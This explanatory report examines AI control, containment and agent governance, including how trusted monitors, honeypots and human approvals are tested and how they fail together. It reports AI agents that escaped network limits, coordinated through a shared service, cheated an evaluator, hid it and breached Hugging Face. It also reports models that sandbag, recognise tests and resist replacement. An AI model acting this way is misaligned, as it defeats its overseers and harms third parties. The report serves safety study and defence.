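In the tests of risk budgets, simulated thieves followed strategies that the researchers had chosen. Researchers in AI control study a harder case, in which a capable model decides for itself when and how to work against its operators. They assume the model is hostile, because nobody can yet rule that out, and ask whether the deployment would still be safe.

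### How control researchers test safeguards

Engineers normally use "control" to mean keeping a running system on course despite disturbances. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes conventional monitoring from the control of systems that may try to undermine it. Conventional monitoring, such as filtering a chatbot's replies or logging its actions, suits almost any AI system. Operators need a different kind of test if the model may be trying to defeat the monitoring.

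According to Gooen's Delegation Risk, AI control usually combines an untrusted model, which is powerful but may be deceptive, with a trusted model, which is weaker but reliable. It also uses a limited amount of work from people the operators trust.

Suppose an untrusted coding model proposes 2,000 changes a day and engineers have time to review 40. A trusted model rates how suspicious each change looks, and the engineers review the 40 it rates highest. The system can also discard a suspicious change and give the task to the trusted model, which may do it less well but is less likely to sabotage it.

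Researchers test the arrangement by having a strong model play the attacker and counting how often it gets a harmful change into the finished software. They judge the whole system because parts that look good on their own can still fail together. For example, if the trusted model rates a harmful change as suspicious but rates a hundred harmless ones higher, the engineers never review the harmful one.

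Ordinary safety tests check whether a model behaves well, but good behaviour is weak evidence if the model can recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. When Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded the tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment.

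A control test avoids part of this problem because the testers ask the model to attack instead of relying on its good behaviour. But they still need it to make a real effort, and if it held back, the safeguards would look stronger than they are. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues list better tests for it among their priorities.

They also point out that a model could behave worse than anything testers find. A developer can still use the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low risk, but the argument is only as good as the attacks the testers tried.

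### Evidence that models work against their operators

In controlled experiments, models have tried to avoid being replaced, to copy themselves elsewhere and to blackmail people. Bengio and colleagues treat these as possible early warnings. The experiments show separate abilities under particular conditions, and the researchers judge that current systems aren't capable enough to escape human control altogether.

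A more serious case occurred outside the laboratory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026, and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the agents were already collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face.

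*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes the agents as breaking out to cheat on their assigned tasks, which is a narrower aim than escaping human control for good. But the concealment matters when choosing safeguards, because an operator who expects only accidents has no reason to look for it.

In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly says the immediate lesson of the incident is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did.

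According to the panel, people could lose control if an agent has a misaligned goal, is able to pursue it and works in an environment that doesn't stop it. Containment addresses the environment. AI control does too, but adds people and models that check the agent's actions for signs of the misaligned goal. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. In its preliminary report, it found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to the news outlet Rudaw.

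### Containment and control on four points

| | Architectural containment | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assumed | Error, hijacking or hostile intent | A capable model that deliberately works against its operators |
| Where trust is placed | Boundaries, permission rules and the people who set them | A weaker model and a few human reviewers, as well as the boundaries |
| What is measured | Permissions removed, outside attacks blocked, size of the possible loss | How often a model playing the attacker causes harm despite the safeguards |
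| What counts as success | The loss stays within a limit, whatever the component does | The safeguards hold against the strongest attack the testers can find |

In principle, containment covers a wider range of threats than AI control, since a blocked network connection stops both a mistaken agent and a hostile one. But it has been tested against fewer of them. The CaMeL and Progent papers tested their systems against instructions planted by outsiders, Noyan used honest task descriptions, and ElBendary ran no attacks. None of the four tested containment against a model that studies its boundary and plans a way through.

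Official guidance has a similar gap. Alongside the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues published a companion report on managing the risks of agents, with ten principles that begin with least privilege. They write that its safeguards "address agents that are compromised, misused, or malfunctioning". The report does not cover agents that work as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals. However, one principle does address resistance, by requiring that people can stop an agent at any point and that the agent can't tamper with the means of stopping it.

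The two approaches also have different points of failure. If a designer makes a mistake in a permission rule, containment fails even with a well-behaved model. Control has an additional weak point in the trusted model. Nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that oversee others, which Bengio and colleagues call a core research gap. Many monitors read the text of a model's reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. Training the model against a monitor's verdicts may also make the monitor less reliable.

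One alternative, still a research proposal, is a guardrail with no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety rule and block the action if the risk were too high.

Routine tests are also a poor measure of the risk from a hostile model. Testers will find an ordinary error that occurs once in 10,000 operations if they run enough of them. A model that chooses when to cause harm has no such fixed rate, so it could pass a million routine trials and still cause harm in the next one. Gooen plans to connect risk budgets to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. He would allow a component at the second level a risk of one in 10,000 per operation, and a component at the third level one in a million. Routine testing can't show that a model that may be hostile meets either limit.

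Containment and control have different standards of success, so the same system can meet one and fail the other. If a hijacked email reader can do nothing worse than choose the wrong type of question, containment has succeeded even if nobody notices the attack. A control researcher might accept a coding model with access to live systems as long as reviewers reliably stop harmful changes in time, while a containment designer would want to remove that access.

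The safety frameworks that AI companies publish mostly address how dangerous a model's abilities are. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most of these commitments remain voluntary. In OpenAI's framework, as Gooen describes it, a model is rated "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Such a rating can determine when a company needs stronger safeguards, but finding out whether those safeguards would hold against the model takes a separate test.

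### The same safeguards, used differently

Architectural containment and AI control share many tools. Both separate more trusted parts of a system from less trusted ones, restrict access, keep records and limit how fast an agent can act. AI control assumes that the model may work against its operators, which changes what each tool has to do.

Containment separates components so that the one reading an attacker's text can't act on it. Control separates them by how much the operators trust each model, so a strong model can be untrusted even if it has never read an outsider's text. For example, a control researcher might distrust CaMeL's planner, even though CaMeL gives it special privileges.

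Records help investigators after an accident even if the agent keeps them itself. If the model is hostile, the log has to be out of the agent's reach, and someone has to read it soon enough to act. The companion report recommends logs that reveal any tampering. It also cites Google's warning that logs need their own protection because they can contain sensitive information.

A limit on how often an agent can act slows the growth of a loss in containment, and in control it also gives reviewers time. If the coding model in the earlier example could propose only 500 changes a day, the same 40 reviews would cover 8% of them instead of 2%. Slowing an agent's tool calls is the mildest of several responses in IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which the companion report describes. For more serious problems, the operator isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts the agent down permanently.

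Some control methods make little sense unless the model might choose to misbehave. In Delegation Risk, Gooen suggests honeypots, which are fake opportunities to do something forbidden, such as a powerful component that a coordinator has no legitimate reason to call. An agent that makes random errors would rarely call it, so a call would be a strong warning. He also suggests having a different component redo the work when one component's output looks suspicious.

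### Gooen's three claims about scheming

Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Gooen argues that a modular structure may make scheming less likely, that control catches it if it happens anyway, and that small budgets limit the damage if control misses it. His research assistant is built from narrow components with small budgets. A trusted monitor checks every hypothesis the assistant generates, a honeypot offers it a fake research direction that looks valuable but dangerous, and a backup coordinator takes over if the main one acts suspiciously.

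Nobody has shown that structure makes scheming less likely. Gooen says that a modular design might limit the opportunities for scheming, but that this is "not proven". Fewer opportunities would be useful, but they wouldn't change what the model is inclined to do, especially if every component runs the same model. He also wants researchers to check whether dividing the work prevents scheming or "just obscures it". It could obscure scheming because a plan spread over several components may look harmless in each of them.

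The largest reductions in scheming that Gooen cites came from training. Deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it acts, reduced the measured rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These results support changing how models are trained but have no bearing on how to arrange them. In the OpenAI incident, agents communicated between runs that were supposed to be isolated, which is a warning about relying on separation. The incident doesn't show what the agents would have done if the isolation had held.

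The claim that control catches scheming has some experimental support, though "catches" is too strong. Gooen cites a 2024 result in which dividing tasks into simpler parts raised the safety of a monitored system from 41% to 70%, because attacks on small tasks were more obvious to the monitor. This is his best evidence for combining the two approaches, but it still leaves a large share of failures. It also can't support his first claim, because an experiment that measures how well a monitor stops attacks starts with a model that is attacking, so it can't show whether the structure would have made the model less willing to attack.

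Whether a budget limits the damage depends on the kind of budget. If software refuses every payment above $5,000, that limit holds whatever the model intends, as long as the model can't get around the software. A shared budget like Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's also depends on charging each action accurately, and a hostile model would have reason to look for undercharged actions.

Gooen's budget depends on his speculative estimate of how likely an agent is to turn against its principal. If that estimate is too low, a component can appear to stay within its budget while posing a much larger risk. His third claim is therefore sound for enforced limits on what a component can do, but not for a budget that relies on predicting its behavior.

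### How closely to watch a component

A component that cannot do harm needs less watching, which is a good answer to the criticism that containment ignores a model's intentions. In the email assistant, reviewers can largely ignore the component that reads messages and concentrate on the one that sends them. If only 200 of the coding model's 2,000 daily changes can affect anything important, engineers who use their 40 reviews on those changes would cover 20% of them, up from 2%.

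Bengio and colleagues argue that risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems combining all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. Both are easy to control. Many everyday requests, such as summarising a document, don't need the most intelligent model.

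This argument holds only if the limits work. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on their network access. An operator who stops watching a component therefore has to keep testing the boundary around it, preferably by having a model try to cross it.

The counter-argument is that useful work often requires dangerous access. Microsoft's Azure agent, for example, can't repair a company's cloud systems without the power to change them. Gooen accepts this argument and rejects limiting capabilities alone, because he expects less limited systems to outcompete limited ones. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are "not always reliable or competitive".

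AI companies face this problem most acutely. According to the Singapore Consensus, they use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can examine them, including to develop new models and automate safety tests. A model can't do this work without access to the systems that produce and check its successors. The potential loss is also hard to limit, because a subtle flaw in a safety test could affect every model that later passes it.

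Both arguments can be right about different parts of the same system. Good structure reduces the number of components that need close watching, and control is most needed for the few that must have dangerous access to do their jobs. Better control can also tempt operators to grant more of that access. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies could use better oversight methods to develop capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor. An attack that got past the monitor would then do more damage than under tighter permissions.

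## Identity, approval and responsibility in agent governance

Agent governance assigns people to decide what an agent may reach, approve exceptions and answer for the result. Someone has to do these jobs however well an operator builds and monitors a boundary. Governance requires an identity for each agent, a record of who delegated authority to it, human approval for some actions, logs, and a way to revoke access.

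### An identity for each agent

Many agents log in with an employee's credentials. If a confidential contract leaks, the log shows only the employee's name, so investigators can't tell whether the employee or the agent sent it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* warns that attackers can exploit such gaps to gain further access.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent its own identity. The agent should be able to prove this identity cryptographically, and the organisation should tie it to a user, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. One central system should issue every identity, so that administrators can find and remove agents that nobody needs any more.

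The industry hasn't settled how separate an agent's identity should be from its user's. Bengio and colleagues report that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard, argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user and instead show both who they are and what the user has allowed them to do. Anthropic is still considering whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may combine the two.

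Permanent credentials are impractical for temporary agents, which a coordinator may create for one small task and delete when the task ends. Some designs therefore issue credentials that expire with the agent.

An identity also doesn't show that an agent is doing what its user wants. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the "hijacked authorized agent" on supercomputers shared by research groups, which has a real user's credentials and permissions and so passes every identity check while following an attacker's instructions. Google Cloud ties each agent's credential to the environment where the agent runs, which stops a thief from using the credential elsewhere. This doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because it uses its credential from within that environment.

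### Authority passed along a chain

If a person instructs a planning agent and the planner instructs another agent, the last agent's identity isn't enough to determine what it may do. Tallam would limit it to unexpired permissions that appear in every link's set, C₁ to Cₙ:

effective authority = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's contract, and someone has mistakenly allowed the agent that does the work to pay invoices.

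| Link in the chain | Read the contract | Email colleagues | Pay invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executor | Yes | Yes | Yes, by mistake |
| Effective authority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the contract contains a hidden instruction to pay an invoice, the system blocks the payment because the planner never had permission to pay invoices and so could not pass it on. According to Tallam, existing permission software usually reduces the chain to one member, often the most recent caller. Here, it would check only the executor and allow the payment.

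In tests of Tallam's implementation, the rule for combining permissions held in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. These results suggest that the rule is practical to enforce, but the tests didn't include a benchmark with live agents, so they don't show that it reduces harm. The rule also can't stop a harmful action that every link allows, such as emailing a confidential clause to the wrong colleague.

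IMDA recommends a similar limit: users can't give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This is harder to apply when an agent serves several people. If a manager and an intern share an agent, giving it the manager's permissions could expose private records to the intern, while limiting it to the permissions they share could make it useless to the manager. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have trouble with such cases.

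### One credential from issue to revocation

The rules for connecting agents to tools in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) use OAuth to issue this authority. Suppose the supplier's contract is in an online document store:

1. The agent's software requests the contract without a token. The document server refuses. Its reply shows where to find the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and which permission the request needs, such as reading files.
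2. The software opens a page from the authorisation server in the employee's browser. Its request names the permission and the document server where it will use the token.
3. The employee consents. The authorisation server returns a code, and the software exchanges it for a token. The exchange also requires a secret that the software created earlier, so an eavesdropper who steals the code can't use it.
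4. The software attaches the token to every request. The document server has to check that the token is meant for that server, and it may not accept or forward tokens meant for others. A malicious connector therefore can't take a token it receives and use it to open the document store.
5. The employee asks the agent to edit the contract. The server refuses because the token allows only reading, and the software requests a new token that also allows writing. The employee has to consent again.
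6. Once the token has expired or become invalid, the server rejects it.

The fifth step makes permissions accumulate because the new request includes everything the software asked for before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. After a long session, the agent may be able to read, write and delete even though its current task requires only reading. Parkinson and colleagues' scheme of leased permissions avoids this by making the agent pay to keep them.

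The first step can also grant too much access. If the server's refusal doesn't specify a permission, the software requests every permission on the server's published list. Server operators are supposed to list only the permissions needed for basic use, but if an operator lists them all, every new user's agent gets broad access.

Authorisation is also optional in the protocol. Connectors that run on the user's computer are meant to take credentials from their environment instead of following the authorisation steps, so a local connector may hold a long-lived key with broad access without the user seeing a consent page.

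Revocation depends mostly on the authorisation server, and the protocol lets whoever runs that server decide how it works. Some of these servers also issue a refresh token, which lets the software obtain new access tokens without asking the employee again. If an administrator cancels only the access token, the agent may therefore soon have another. If the document server verifies tokens without contacting the authorisation server, a cancelled token can still work until it expires.

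Revocation also does not undo what the agent has already done or stop helpers that have credentials of their own. Under Tallam's rule, withdrawing a permission from the employee also withdraws it from every agent further down the chain, if the system uses the current chain for each check. Bengio and colleagues leave to future research how to retire agents safely, including how to revoke credentials, end background tasks and preserve evidence.

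*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes agent-specific credentials to make OAuth's broad permissions more precise, according to Bengio and colleagues. It also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that a service can verify. The employee's request might become permission to read one contract and email one colleague. The resulting rules could still be too broad, a problem that task-based permission systems also have.

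A Model Context Protocol extension now lets companies grant access through their central login system without each employee's consent. Employees receive their connections when they first log in. This replaces many hurried decisions with one that an administrator can consider carefully. But the administrator decides before anyone has given the agent a task, so the access works more like a fixed role than a permission for one job.

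### Records that lead to a response

Investigators need a record of how an agent made its decisions as well as what it did. Bengio and colleagues recommend recording each tool call with its details and result, the plans the agent rejected, and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. If several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep their records consistent. OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of their agent's actions, which they can check without having to approve every step.

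A log reduces harm only if someone reviews it in time. Li and colleagues' system, AEGIS, automates this review on a computing cluster. Each job has a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data it may use. A program on each machine records the agent's system calls and sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the job's profile. AEGIS slows the agent down for minor violations, withdraws access to files or suspends the job for more serious ones, and ends the job and revokes its credentials for critical ones.

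AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack it was tested against, with a median delay of less than a second, which is still long enough to send a short file. It raised no false alarms on the harmless work tested. In a separate comparison, the profiles alone detected 75% of attacks. Detecting the rest required patterns from known attacks, which a new attack might not match.

### What a 93% approval rate means

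Many designs rely on a person to stop actions that the software fails to block. The best-known evidence on how well this works is that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

A 93% approval rate alone doesn't show how many harmful requests a user stops. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the user approves 930. The user stops all ten if they are among the 70 refusals, but lets about nine through if the refusals are random.

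The first case is unlikely because users paid less attention to the prompts over time. But Anthropic's engineers don't report how many harmful requests users approved, so nobody can calculate from these figures how often the human check failed.

Anthropic's sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%, which leaves about 160 of every 1,000. Users might consider those more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't measure this, and Anthropic gives no separate approval rate for the remaining prompts.

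Anthropic's automatic reviewer can take over more of the approvals. It misses about 17% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 20 of 10,000 commands were overeager, it would block about 17 of them and about 40 harmless ones. Most of those 57 blocked commands would be false alarms, so a person who reviewed them all might start approving them by habit too.

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic thinks the experienced users are supervising the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. That can work for a long coding task, where a mistake may be visible before it matters, but not for an email or a payment that takes effect immediately.

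Attackers can also target the person who approves an agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps*, which anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. This helps people who can't read the command, but if a hijacked model writes the explanation, they may approve a command that does something quite different from what the explanation says. A safer request would also show the exact recipient, amount or file, using ordinary code rather than the model to display it.

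### Approval as the last safeguard

Several containment designs require a person's approval as the last step. A person approves the email assistant's replies, larger permissions in Progent, and purchases beyond the shared risk budget. Gooen's fault tree assumes that human approval fails one time in ten. If people refused requests at random, at the rate seen in Claude Code, approval would fail more than nine times in ten.

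A designer should use approval for a few decisions that a person can understand, and limit the damage a wrong approval can do. IMDA suggests asking for approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and letting users add their own conditions, such as a price limit on purchases. If the reviewer is unavailable, the system should refuse the action.

Dayos, a company that makes software for automating office work, applied this approach to its own IT requests. IMDA's case study describes three levels:

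| Type of request | Share of requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and fully reversible, such as a password reset | 60% | Complete it without an engineer, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| Moderate and partly reversible, such as repairing a failed connection | 30% | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair for an engineer to approve |
| Serious and hard to reverse, such as a security change | 10% | Nothing |

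Engineers have to approve fewer than a third of the requests, which should leave them more time for each. But the first level is riskier than it looks. If an impostor requests a password reset, Dayos can reverse the reset, but it can't take back what the impostor has read in the account. The person who made the request also confirms the agent's solution. The classification is based on whether the company can undo the action, but it should also be based on what someone could do before the company notices.

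IMDA recommends auditing the reviewers as well as the agents. An organisation can track how often reviewers reject or change a request and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections or very fast responses may mean that reviewers have stopped reading the requests. Rejection rates are ambiguous in the same way as the 93% figure, so a more direct test would be to mix known harmful requests in with the real ones and count how many of them the reviewers refuse.

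### What the main documents ask for

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus assigns duties under each of its ten principles. For least privilege, the company that builds the agent should limit permissions to the current task and check each use of a tool. The organisation that deploys the agent should adapt those limits to its own circumstances, decide which actions need fresh authorisation and avoid giving the agent too much access to the host computer. Cloud platforms should supply isolated environments with limited access to files and the network.

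Whoever controls the product has to enforce the isolation. It is easy to identify who that is for a single company's product. It is harder for an open-source agent, because the developer can recommend limits but doesn't control the computers where people install it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that least privilege can't depend on developers alone.

IMDA's framework is more practical, with examples from companies and separate duties for executives, product teams, security staff and users. It also distinguishes an agent's "action-space", or what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, or how freely it can decide what to do. An agent that can change a database but must follow a fixed procedure has a large action-space and little autonomy. The two concepts correspond closely to least privilege and least agency.

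The Bank of Singapore limits the agents it uses to draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth. Each agent either extracts information, drafts or checks, and it starts only when a set workflow calls it. People check the results and make the final decisions. This is decomposition within an ordinary business process. The case study reports no error rates, so it doesn't show whether this design made the memos safer.

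*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list of ten risks, four of which bear directly on governance: abuse of identity and privilege, failures that spread between agents, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents that conceal what they do or act on their own initiative. OWASP is an open community of security specialists, and more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025).

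The OWASP list also uses the principle of least agency, according to TechRepublic. The list came out in December 2025, before ElBendary's paper, so ElBendary's contribution is the contracts and checks for enforcing the principle, not the principle itself.

When Bengio and colleagues published their report in July 2026, the US standards agency NIST had projects under way on tests of agent hijacking, levels of trust for tools, and agent identity and authorisation. It was also planning reports on securing AI systems, including those with several agents. Its general AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, asks organisations to decide explicitly whether to deploy a system. The table below leaves NIST out because its guidance for agents was still in development.

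The EU AI Act is the only binding document of the five, and its duties take effect in stages. Its detailed rules on logging and human oversight apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, mostly based on their use rather than how much damage they could do. For example, the rules cover an agent that ranks job applicants but may not cover a coding agent that could delete a company's database.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires automatic logs and a way for people to interrupt the system and override its output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The Act has no explicit rule on task-level permissions. Bengio and colleagues find that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulatory requirement, although official guidance in Singapore, China and elsewhere recommends it.

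| | Singapore Consensus companion report | IMDA framework | OWASP top ten | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | No | No | No | Yes |
| Task-level permissions | Yes | Yes | Least privilege and least agency | No explicit rule |
| Decomposition | Only in examples | Suggests separating agents by function | Lists insecure messages between agents as a risk | No explicit rule |
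| Cumulative risk limit | Not among its ten principles | Remaining risk should be tolerable | Caps on the blast radius | Overall remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Isolation | Yes | Yes, especially for running code | Lists unexpected code execution as a risk | No explicit rule |
| Approval | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | For the same actions, and others that users choose | Human oversight | Human oversight, with the power to stop the system |
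| Logging | Yes, in a form that reveals tampering | Yes | Not among its ten risks | Yes, automatic |

### Who sets a risk budget and who pays

No entry in the table is a risk budget with a running total. OWASP's caps on the blast radius come closest. Bengio and colleagues describe them as a way to stop one agent's failure from setting off others, which can limit the harm from a single incident without limiting the total harm from many. Approval thresholds don't limit totals either. If a company requires approval only for purchases above $1,000, an agent can make 300 purchases of $900 each and spend $270,000 without review.

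IMDA and the EU AI Act ask organisations to judge the risk that remains after all the safeguards. A risk budget could make that judgement more concrete by giving it an amount, a period and a running total. A regulator that required one would also have to decide how companies should estimate losses. Otherwise, a company could meet the requirement by assuming that its agents rarely fail.

Limits in physical units avoid some of this difficulty. AEGIS can cap how much data an agent reads or sends, which the software can measure without estimating what a leak would cost. Users can set the caps themselves or start from a template, or a language model can infer them from the task. However, the amount of data is a poor measure of harm, because a password is far smaller than a public video but more harmful to leak.

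The risk-budget proposals mostly let the organisation that runs the agents set the limit. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's example, the purchasing company chooses the daily limit, but it also relies on whoever runs the pricing service and writes the tool specifications. In Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, the agent's owner sets the limits. Any of these parties can make a mistake that allows more risk than the organisation intended.

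A ledger can block a purchase, but it leaves open who pays if the price was wrong. The company bears the loss first, and its contracts and the law determine whether it can recover anything from the supplier of the agent or the pricing service. IMDA advises companies to agree on these obligations in advance, including security arrangements and performance guarantees, and to reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps. Insurance could spread the cost, but according to Bengio and colleagues, the methods for pricing agents' failures and assigning responsibility for them are immature.

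The loss may also fall on someone who had no part in setting the budget. If the purchasing agent leaks a supplier's confidential terms, the supplier loses business, but the company may count only the compensation it expects to pay. It will then set the limit too high from the supplier's point of view. Better containment can't correct this, because the software would still enforce the limit the company chose. Only a contract, a regulator or a court can make the company count the supplier's loss.

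Governance determines who has to limit an agent and who answers for the harm it causes, and containment enforces the limit. For the fifty purchasing agents, executives would set the acceptable loss, the product team would build the ledger and permission checks, the cloud platform would isolate the agents, and a named manager would approve exceptions. Someone also has to verify that these parts work together. For example, a misunderstanding left Claude's security tests connected to the internet.

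## Whether combined safeguards fail together

Proposals for containment, AI control and agent governance all recommend several layers of safeguards, on the theory that each layer will stop most of what gets past the others. How well this works depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose an agent system has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Nuclear engineers don't assume that backup equipment fails independently, because a single flood or maintenance mistake can disable three pumps at once, which they call a common-cause failure.

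Their simplest way of allowing for it is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting all of them. If n components each fail with probability p, then roughly

P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If β is 10%, the probability that all three safeguards fail is 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or about 1.1%. This is about eleven times the figure for independent safeguards, even though 90% of each safeguard's failures are independent of the others.

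| Safeguards, each missing 10% | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A fourth safeguard barely lowers the rate, because the rate can't fall below βp, which is 1% here. Halving β would cut the rate for three safeguards to about 0.6%. An operator who already has three should therefore look for what they have in common before adding another.

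The model is crude because a real shared cause may defeat two safeguards and leave the third working. It also treats failures as random. Engineers can estimate β for pumps from records of past breakdowns, but an attacker who finds a weakness common to every safeguard will use it each time.

### What agent safeguards have in common

The base model is an obvious shared cause, and as the fake cookie notices showed, adding a different model doesn't always remove it.

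A proxy can also be a shared cause of failure. If one proxy filters destinations, attaches credentials and records traffic, a single flaw in it can defeat all three safeguards, even if they appear separate in a diagram. A credential store has the same weakness if one administrator's key unlocks every agent's credentials.

Safeguards that rely on the same people can fail together, and this dependence is easy to overlook. A company may run several monitors, but their alerts usually go to one security team. If that team is overloaded or misjudges the alerts, having several monitors doesn't make up for it.

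Safeguards can overlap completely without any accident or attack. Noyan's list of forbidden permissions, for example, blocked nothing that the classifier hadn't already withheld.

### What the published miss rates imply

A single safeguard is more likely to fail when an attacker can try repeatedly. Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 show a success rate of about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% for 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could account for the increase, because 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. With a 1.1% chance per attempt, the rate for three safeguards with a shared cause of failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be about two-thirds.

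Claude Code's automatic reviewer misses about 17% of overeager actions. Suppose it also missed 17% of the actions that follow a successful injection. If its misses were independent of the agent's, a persistent attacker, who fools the agent 5.5% of the time, would get past both about 0.9% of the time (0.055 × 0.17). If everything that fooled the agent also fooled the reviewer, the attacker would get past both 5.5% of the time. This range is a guess, because Anthropic measured the miss rate on overeager agents, not on agents following an attacker's instructions.

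Later models have improved on a related measure. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to persuade a model to give forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't replace those for Opus 4.7, because the tests involve a user asking for something forbidden, whereas prompt injection hides instructions in content the agent reads.

### OpenAI's test environment in 2026

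The incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case of agent safeguards failing together. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, so it ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. But they could all reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and many used the same credential for it.

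Almost everything that went wrong involved that service. It had internet access so that it could download packages, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. They also used it to leave messages for one another and, later, to get into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for the answers to their test ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

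OpenAI had several chances to intervene:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the next stage of the incident did not know how significant this was.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the test and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the test could continue.
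- On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The June alert came two weeks before the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers. Detection had worked, but nobody acted on the alert in a way that stopped the agents. OpenAI blames this on weak procedures for passing on warnings and responding to them, rather than on an overloaded team.

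Other safeguards were never switched on. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test ran without the company's usual system prompts, automatic reviewer or monitoring of the models' reasoning. Treating the test as an exception removed several safeguards at once.

OpenAI later found that its production software and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. It also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so this result may overstate how well they would detect a new one.

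The agents were not independent either. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings, and copies of a model share whatever it learns. Still, some copies refused to join in. Agents also influenced each other's decisions through the message board. One recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

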